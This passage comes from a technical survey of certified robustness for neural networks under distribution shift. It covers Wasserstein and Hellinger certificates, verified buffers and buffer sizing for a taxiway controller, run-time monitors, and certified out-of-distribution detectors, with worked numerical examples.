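worst average loss within ρ ≤ γρ + φ + sampling error.

For a fixed γ, the limit rises in a straight line with ρ.

The method requires a smooth loss, meaning one with a limit on how fast its slope can change. If γ is above that limit, the search has a single peak and is easy. The search is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so Sinha and colleagues use exponential linear units, which are smoother. On MNIST, their choice of γ met the single-peak condition for 98% of the training images.

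In their experiments, the certificate was almost tight near the value of ρ that the network had reached in training. But their plots leave out the sampling error, and the researchers warn that including it may make the bounds too large for security-critical use. A developer can avoid the sampling error by certifying the test set itself, but this gives no guarantee for the wider population of inputs.

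This certificate limits the average loss, and converting it into a limit on accuracy gives a weaker guarantee. With the usual cross-entropy loss, every misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so the share of misclassified inputs is at most the bound divided by 0.69. Suppose γ = 2, φ = 0.1 and the sampling error is negligible. If every input moves by 0.2, ρ is 0.04, the average loss is at most 0.18, and accuracy is at least 74%. If every input moves by 0.55, the loss bound exceeds 0.69, and the certificate no longer guarantees any accuracy.

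### Distances inside the network

*On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2022) avoids the smoothness requirement by measuring distance inside the network, between the vectors its last layer receives. The last layer is linear, so the search for the worst case is easy, and the method works for the error rate as well as the loss. The paper applies it to networks trained on several sources of data in the hope that these networks will also work on an unseen source.

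Distances inside a network have no natural scale, so Mehra and colleagues move every source input to the nearest point that the last layer misclassifies and use the distance to the resulting dataset as their unit. At a distance of 1, the accuracy guarantee is empty because there is a dataset with zero accuracy. The guarantee is already weak at 0.5. Their distance is based on squared movements, so half the distance corresponds to a quarter of the total squared movement, which is enough to get at least a quarter of the inputs misclassified.

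Accuracy on real data can be much higher than the worst-case guarantee. At a distance of about 1.2, where the certificate guarantees no accuracy, one network was still 75% to 90% accurate on different unseen datasets. Mehra and colleagues also found a large gap between certified and measured loss. They reduced the certified loss by training on worst-case points in the network's internal representation, which slightly lowered accuracy on the source data. Some of the gap may be unavoidable, because a point in that representation may not correspond to any real image.

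To use the certificate, a developer must know how far the new data lie from the original data, as measured inside this particular network. A limit on fog density, for example, isn't enough to determine that distance, because two networks may respond to the same fog quite differently.

### Shifts that change the mixture

All the distances above depend on how far inputs move. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H, which depends on how the probabilities of the same inputs change. If an input z has probability p(z) in the old data and q(z) in the new data, then

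H² = 1 − Σ √(p(z)·q(z)),

where the sum runs over all inputs. H is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common.

Their bound requires only the mean and variance of the model's loss on the original data, and a maximum value for the loss. It needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works for large ImageNet models. For an error rate e, it simplifies to

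worst error rate = sin²(arcsin √e + arccos(1 − H²)).

A model with 90% accuracy on the original distribution is guaranteed at least 80% accuracy on a shifted distribution at a Hellinger distance of H = 0.1, 68% at 0.2, 25% at 0.5 and zero from 0.83. These figures assume that the original error rate is known exactly, but Weber and colleagues also give a version that allows for sampling error.

A shift of this kind occurs when ISO's voice recogniser is used on a group that is 80% men instead of the intended 50%. The Hellinger distance between the two mixtures is 0.23. Since the recogniser misclassifies 10% of inputs from the intended mixture, this distance guarantees an accuracy of at least 64% on the new one. The distance alone can't give a better guarantee, because a shift of the same size could raise the error rate from 10% to 36%. A better guarantee is possible if only the proportion of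 men is known to have changed. In the worst case, all the errors are on men's voices, so the recogniser is wrong for 20% of men. In a group that is 80% men, this is an error rate of 16%, so accuracy is at least 84%.

The Hellinger distance is unsuitable for new inputs. Suppose one corner pixel is always black in the old images and one brightness step lighter in the new ones. No image occurs in both datasets, so H is 1 and the guarantee provides no useful bound, although the change is invisible. Kumar and colleagues criticise distances of this type for that reason. Their own method adds noise, which makes the two datasets overlap again.

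### Not knowing the size of the shift

All these guarantees depend on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance. A developer can instead start from the accuracy the system needs and calculate how large a shift it can tolerate. If the noisy classifier with σ = 0.5 and 90% accuracy must stay above 80%, it can tolerate an average shift of up to 0.126. This calculation gives the developer a specific limit, but no evidence that the actual shift will stay below it.

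Such evidence is easier to find when the shift has a physical meaning. If a camera's specification limits colour errors to a factor of √2 in each channel, the colour shift can't exceed 0.87. A shift of that size lowers the accuracy of the classifier with parameter noise of σ = 10 by at most 3.5 points. For the single-channel classifier, it is enough to know that the change is a colour shift, whatever its size.

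A developer could also wait for new data and estimate the shift from them, but this works badly in pixel distance. The estimate pairs each photograph in one set with a different photograph in the other, so it can be large even if both sets come from the same camera and nothing has shifted. Pairing by label also requires labels for the new data, and with enough labels the developer can measure the new accuracy directly. The guarantees are therefore most useful before the new data exist, and for changes that a few parameters describe well.

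Even with a correct estimate of the average shift, we know little about any one group of inputs. Suppose 10% of the images, all from one hospital, move by 1.0 and the rest don't move. With σ = 0.5, accuracy on that hospital's images could fall from 84% to 16%, while overall accuracy would fall by less than 7 points.

### Proxy certificates and shifted data

Some recent certificates also hold only on average but do not account for a shift. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* presents a low-compute proxy for randomized smoothing. The proxy approves a prediction if the network is confident enough about a single noisy copy of the input. The developer sets the confidence threshold by running the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs, the calibration set. On average, the proxy is guaranteed to wrongly approve at most 5% of future inputs. An approval is wrong if an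 attacker has changed the label with a perturbation inside the stated radius.

On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, while the full certificate covered 70%. The proxy needed 51 runs of the network per image, compared with 2,000 for the full certificate, and wrongly approved 2.3%.

The guarantee assumes that future inputs, before any attack, come from the same distribution as the calibration set. It allows an attacker to perturb each input but not to choose which inputs arrive. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the guarantee does not cover shifted distributions, individual inputs, or individual classes.

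Results for single classes on CIFAR-10 suggest how much a shift can matter. At a radius of 0.25, the calibration target is a wrong-approval rate of 1.6% on unattacked inputs, because an attack can raise that rate to the 5% limit. The rate for trucks is 2.6%, which an attack could raise to 7.5% by the same formula. A system that received only trucks could therefore exceed the limit, even though trucks were in the calibration set. Fog might do more harm, since it could make the network less confident, and wrong approvals are concentrated just above the threshold. At a radius of 0.12, the rate was 10–11% among inputs with fairly low scores and 0.1% among the tenth with the highest scores.

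The guarantee has no term for the size of a shift, but one can add a crude term. If 10% of inputs come from a new source and the proxy wrongly approves all of them, the overall rate of wrong approvals could reach 14.5%.

The proposed remedy is to recalibrate on recent inputs, which needs no labels. With σ = 0.5 and a 5% limit, recalibration takes at least 62 inputs at a radius of 0.25 and 244 at a radius of 0.5. With fewer, the proxy approves nothing. The recent inputs must also be free of attacks, and the 5% limit isn't guaranteed between the start of the shift and the recalibration.

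## Verifying a wider region and detecting inputs outside it

A developer who doesn't know how far inputs will stray can verify a buffer around the declared domain, so that the proof still holds for inputs slightly outside it. The developer can also check inputs at run time and stop using the network's output once an input has left the verified region. Both precautions work well for networks with only a few inputs and much less well for networks that take images.

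### The largest region that verifies

Before choosing a buffer, a developer needs to know how far the proof can extend. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO/IEC, 2021), an overview of robustness assessment, uses the term "maximum stable space" for the largest region that can be proved. It lists three types of tool for proving one: solvers, optimisation techniques and abstract interpretation, which includes interval bound propagation.

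For a ball, only the radius can vary, and repeated halving finds the largest one that verifies. A box has two limits for every input, so there are many ways to enlarge it. Take the earlier network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with a declared domain in which both inputs run from −0.5 to 0.5. The requirement that y is at least 0 holds as long as x₁ + x₂ is at most 2. A search that enlarges one side at a time goes like this:

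1. Raise the upper limit of x₁ until the verifier finds a violation. The limit reaches 1.5.
2. Do the same for x₂. Its limit can't move from 0.5, because 1.5 + 0.5 is already 2.
3. Lower the two lower limits. They can go down as far as one likes.

Raising both upper limits together would have brought each to 1.0. In both boxes, neither upper limit can rise further on its own, but the first box has no buffer against high values of x₂. A developer should therefore decide beforehand how much each input is likely to drift, and widen the box in proportion.

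*Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle guided Numerical Optimization* (2023) presents MaRVeL, a search tool for such regions. Using counterexamples to guide the search made the average diameter of the regions 1.8 times larger. MaRVeL took 19.9 times as long as earlier tools, mostly because it uses a more accurate verifier. When it stopped at the first region that failed, it took 6.5 times as long.

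For a network with few inputs, one can also divide the whole operating range into small boxes and verify each one, as the software company MathWorks does in one of its examples. Adding a buffer around the range takes many more boxes as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs and ten divisions per input, the range has 100 boxes, and a buffer one box thick on every side adds 44. With five inputs, the range has 100,000 boxes, and the same buffer adds 148,832.

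### Sizing a buffer

The buffer has to allow for sensor error, because the network receives sensor readings rather than true values, and for the time the rest of the system needs to react. Suppose a controller should keep an aircraft on a taxiway at heading errors of up to 10 degrees. The sensor is off by at most 0.5 degrees, the heading changes by at most 2 degrees per second, and a pilot needs 1.5 seconds to take over.

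To avoid false alarms, the system calls the pilot only when the reading passes 10.5 degrees. The true heading error could by then be 11 degrees. It could reach 14 degrees before the pilot has control, and the reading could reach 14.5. The buffer must therefore extend 4.5 degrees beyond the declared domain. If the sensor also drifts by up to 0.1 degrees a month and is calibrated every six months, the alarm threshold and the outer edge of the buffer must both move out by another 0.6 degrees.

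Many sensors have no strict maximum error. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, about 1.2% of readings are off by more than 0.5 degrees. At ten readings per second, that happens about once every eight seconds. Fewer errors exceed a wider buffer, but some still can, so the guarantee for the whole system holds only with some probability, even though the proof about the network is exact.

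A buffer moves the edge of the verified region outward, but the proof still does not cover inputs beyond that edge. With the buffer, the network provably meets its requirement up to a reading of 14.5 degrees, but its behaviour at 14.6 is as unverified as it was at 10.1 without the buffer. The ReLU terms that made errors begin just outside the original box can do the same for the larger one. The buffer is useful because the limits on sensor error and turning speed give a reason to believe that readings will stay inside it. The strip that a global Lipschitz constant guarantees can also serve as a buffer and needs no new proof.

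A requirement that is right for the declared domain may also be wrong in the buffer. If the correct label changes there, a network proven to keep the original label will misclassify the inputs whose label has changed.

### What a larger radius costs in accuracy

For image classifiers, adding a buffer means certifying a larger radius, which usually requires a network trained for it. Mao and colleagues' comparison of certified training methods shows the drawbacks. The table gives their results for MTL-IBP, which trains on a mix of attacks and interval bounds.

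| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, MTL-IBP | Certified accuracy, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | 78.8% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 27.7% |

Tripling the radius lowers ordinary accuracy by less than half a point on handwritten digits, but increasing it from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowers ordinary accuracy by 24.5 points.

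The CIFAR-10 buffer also weakens the guarantee inside the original radius. Suppose a developer declares robustness at 2/255 but trains the network for 8/255 as a buffer. That network's ordinary accuracy is 54.3%, and certified accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, so it can be certified at 2/255 on at most 54.3% of images. The network trained for 2/255 is certified at that radius on 64.4%.

Mao and colleagues link the loss of accuracy to how strongly training has to constrain the network. They measure this constraint as the ratio of the range of outputs the network can actually produce to the wider range that interval propagation computes. A ratio close to 1 means the interval bounds are nearly exact, which requires tight restrictions on the weights. At small radii, the networks with the lowest ratios had the highest certified accuracy. Networks trained for larger radii had much higher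 ratios, and loosening the constraint there could lower certified accuracy.

Some of the drawbacks of verifying a wider region are different with randomized smoothing. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet results, using their best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ₂ radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
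| 2.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

The rows for radii 1.0 and 2.0 have the same noise level, so a developer who declares a radius of 1.0 and wants a buffer of the same width loses no ordinary accuracy. However, only 19% of images are both correctly classified and verified out to 2.0, compared with 37% out to 1.0. Extending the radius to 3.0 requires heavier noise, which also lowers ordinary accuracy by 13 points. Even a radius of 1.0 is small, allowing a change of only 8 brightness steps in each of 1,000 pixels.

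Newer designs still lose accuracy when trained for a larger radius. LipNeXt, a 2026 network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, loses 16 percentage points of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet when trained for a radius of 1 instead of 0.14.

### Why a fresh certificate is no entry check

According to ISO/IEC, the question for formal methods when conditions change is whether the new conditions still belong to the domain where the properties are provable. A certificate computed for each input as it arrives cannot answer this, even if it is large, because the calculation uses only the predictions for the input and its neighbours, not the training data or the declared domain.

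Cullen and colleagues argue that one can't tell from a certificate whether someone has altered an input, because both correct and incorrect predictions can have one. Altered inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, since they often lie near a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. They consider a missing certificate the only reliable signal.

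*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that the heuristic can fail. One altered ImageNet photograph still looked natural, but a smoothed classifier labelled it wrongly and gave it a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. Both certificates were correct, because the altered photograph lay outside the certified ball around the original.

On CIFAR-10, altered images had larger average radii than ordinary ones at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, the two averages were almost equal at σ = 0.25, but altered images had smaller average radii at the two higher levels, such as 0.38 against 0.61 at σ = 0.5. A rule that accepts only inputs with large radii might therefore reject many altered images on ImageNet but favour them on CIFAR-10. Natural changes such as fog tend to shrink certified radii, so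 a run of small radii can be a useful warning, but a large radius does not prove that the input is familiar.

Treating every missing certificate as an alarm would cause many false alarms. It would flag 35% of the images that the MTL-IBP network trained at 8/255 labels correctly, and 18% of those that the network trained at 2/255 labels correctly.

Such alarms can still carry a guarantee against small attacks. The networks of Leino and colleagues abstain whenever the margin is at most ε times its Lipschitz constant, which stops every attack that changes the label with a perturbation of at most ε. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector with this type of guarantee for ℓ₂ perturbations, but it also refuses some unaltered inputs. The paper contrasts this detector with an earlier one that raises no false alarms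 but misses some attacks. Which is preferable depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm does more harm. In either case, the guarantee doesn't apply to a photograph from a new source, because it isn't a slightly altered copy of a familiar one.

### Range checks and activation monitors

For a network with a few physical inputs and a box-shaped verified region, the simplest and best check is to compare each reading with its lower and upper limits. With five inputs, this takes ten comparisons and gives an exact answer. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* suggests using verified regions as run-time "guards" in this way.

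A range check tests whether a sensor reading falls within the verified region, but not whether the reading is accurate. If a sensor freezes at a heading error of 3 degrees, its readings keep passing the check even as the aircraft turns off the taxiway. The network's output is then provably acceptable for an error of 3 degrees, but not necessarily for the actual error. Detecting this fault requires a second sensor or a test of whether the readings change plausibly over time.

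Range checks are almost useless for images, because every image has pixel values between 0 and 1 and therefore passes. Checking instead whether an image lies in one of the verified balls would reject almost every new photograph.

A monitor can instead check the values inside the network. The developer runs many ordinary inputs through the network and records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one layer. At run time, the system raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its recorded range. Suppose the layer has 512 neurons and the developer uses 50,000 images not used in training. The probability that a new image from the same source pushes a given neuron outside its range is at most 2 in 50,001. Over all 512 neurons, the false-alarm rate should therefore be at most about 2%.

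No similar calculation gives the detection rate. Training teaches a network to separate the classes in its training data, and an unfamiliar object can produce the same internal values as a familiar one. For example, a photograph of an unknown vehicle may activate the neurons for wheels and windows as a car does.

However, a verifier can start a proof from the recorded ranges, treating them as a box of possible values and checking only the layers that follow. If the proof succeeds, the requirement holds for every input that passes the monitor, no matter how far it is from the declared domain. This method can prove a limit on an output, such as a maximum steering angle, but it can't prove that a label is correct.

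### Detectors with certificates of their own

Out-of-distribution data are inputs that clearly don't belong to any of a network's classes. A common detector rejects an input when the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its predicted class, is below a threshold. But ordinary networks often assign high confidence to unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure, a standard remedy, trains the network to give all classes equal probability on a large collection of other images. Even after this training, tiny changes to an unfamiliar image can restore high confidence.

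*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) addressed this with a method called GOOD. It uses interval bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the network's confidence throughout a small ball around an unfamiliar image, and trains the network to make that bound low. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network is given a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten classes. The network's confidence provably stays below 22.7% for every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 from the photograph. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%.

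Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, split the task between two networks. In their method, ProoD, a small network with interval bounds estimates the probability q that an input is familiar. A separate classifier of any design estimates the class probabilities. The final probability of each class is

q · (the classifier's probability) + (1 − q) / K,

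where K is the number of classes. However confident the classifier is, the result can't exceed q + (1 − q)/K. If K is 10 and the small network's q is provably at most 0.2 throughout a ball, the final confidence is at most 0.28. Only the small network needs a proof, so the classifier loses almost no accuracy.

Both groups measure detection by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing scores 50%. The guaranteed AUC replaces each unfamiliar image's confidence with the proven upper limit on that confidence over the ball. The table shows some results. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. GOOD and ProoD used different collections of unfamiliar training images.

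| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy | AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| GOOD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| GOOD, milder training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.01 | 95.0% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
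| ProoD | ImageNet animals | Flowers | 0.01 | 97.3% | 96.9% | 57.5% |

The guarantee is strong when the two kinds of data look very different, such as house numbers and photographs of objects, but near or below the level of guessing when they look similar. The milder version of GOOD enforces the confidence limit only on the 80% of unfamiliar training images that are easiest to tell apart from familiar ones, which improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee.

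Attacks lowered ProoD's AUC to within 1.4 points of the guaranteed value on every unfamiliar dataset in the main comparison. The guaranteed value is therefore low because the detector is weak against worst-case changes, not because the bounds are loose.

An AUC is also a poor guide to how a detector performs at a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images, and every unfamiliar image has higher confidence than exactly 40% of the familiar ones. The AUC is 60%, but the detector accepts every unfamiliar image. Meinke and colleagues concluded that no method at the time, including their own, could give a useful worst-case limit on the share of unfamiliar images accepted at such a threshold.

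Later work extended these methods. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concluded that certified defences couldn't compete with adversarially trained models at a radius of 8/255. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) added a diffusion denoiser and showed how to compute guaranteed limits on confidence for standard detectors as well.

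### The edge of a detector's guarantee

GOOD and ProoD give guarantees for small balls around particular unfamiliar images. If the detector rejects an image, the certificate can show that it would also reject slightly altered versions. But a new kind of image may get high confidence even before it is altered, and then no low upper bound on confidence can be proved. Averaged over a dataset, the guarantees carried over to kinds of image absent from training, and Meinke and colleagues found that they also carried over to a radius of 8/255, about three times the training radius. These results come from chosen datasets and don't cover everything outside the declared domain.

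ProoD has a second guarantee, which covers inputs extremely far away. The last layer of its small network has only negative weights, and the values entering that layer can't be negative. As those values grow, the estimate q falls towards zero and confidence towards 1/K. Meinke and colleagues prove this for any direction in which at least one of the values keeps growing, a condition that held whenever they checked it. This avoids the linear classifier's problem of becoming more certain farther from its training data. The guarantee helps little with images, because pixel values stop at 0 and 1, and it gives no protection just outside the domain.

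*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead certifies the false-alarm rate of WARDEN, a detector that keeps adapting to the inputs it receives. A stress test moved each unfamiliar input part of the way towards its nearest familiar neighbour, as measured by the detector's features.

| Share of the way moved | False alarms on familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs detected |
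|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The certificates held throughout, but detection failed. At 75%, the detector raised an alarm about ten times as often on familiar inputs as on unfamiliar ones. Inputs close to the familiar data are the hardest to detect, and near the edge of the domain they are the ones a developer would most like to be warned about. A buffer covers small departures, so it complements a detector, which works best on large ones.

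Even at the rates in the first row, whoever handles the alarms would have to sort through many false ones. If 1,000 of a million inputs are unfamiliar, the detector finds 615 of them but also raises about 58,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are genuine.

### What a developer should state

The 2023 standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC 24029-2, extends its recommendations to operation and monitoring, according to a catalogue summary of the standard from ISO/IEC (2023). For a claim about robustness to be useful in operation, it should specify five things. Here they are for the taxiway controller, without sensor drift:

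| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Declared domain | True heading errors of up to 10 degrees in either direction, with limits for every other input |
| Verified region | Readings of up to 14.5 degrees, with the proven requirement and the verifier used |
| Buffer | 4.5 degrees: 1.5 for sensor error and 3 for movement during the handover |
| Monitor | Alarm at readings above 10.5 degrees, with a second sensor to catch frozen readings |
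| Fallback | The pilot takes control within 1.5 seconds |

The figures depend on each other. If the pilot needs 3 seconds instead of 1.5, the buffer has to grow by 3 degrees, and the developer must check whether the network can still be verified on the larger region.

An image classifier can't have such a tidy table, because its declared domain is a description, such as daytime photographs from a certain camera, while its verified region is a set of balls around test images. The developer should report the certified accuracy at the declared radius and at the outer edge of the buffer, and how much ordinary accuracy was lost by adding the buffer. For the monitor, the developer should report the false-alarm rate and the detection rate at the threshold in use, and the kinds of unfamiliar data in the test. At least one of those kinds should be close to the declared domain, because how well a monitor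 detects pictures of house numbers is little guide to how well it detects photographs from a slightly different camera.

Beyond the buffer, a developer can only measure how the network behaves. ISO's draft on statistical methods describes these methods as a complement to formal methods, able to explore varying conditions more widely. The developer can use them to report a failure rate beyond the buffer, along with the distribution of inputs behind it. The fallback also needs its own domain, because a backup system that uses the same fogged camera may fail at the same moment as the network it replaces.
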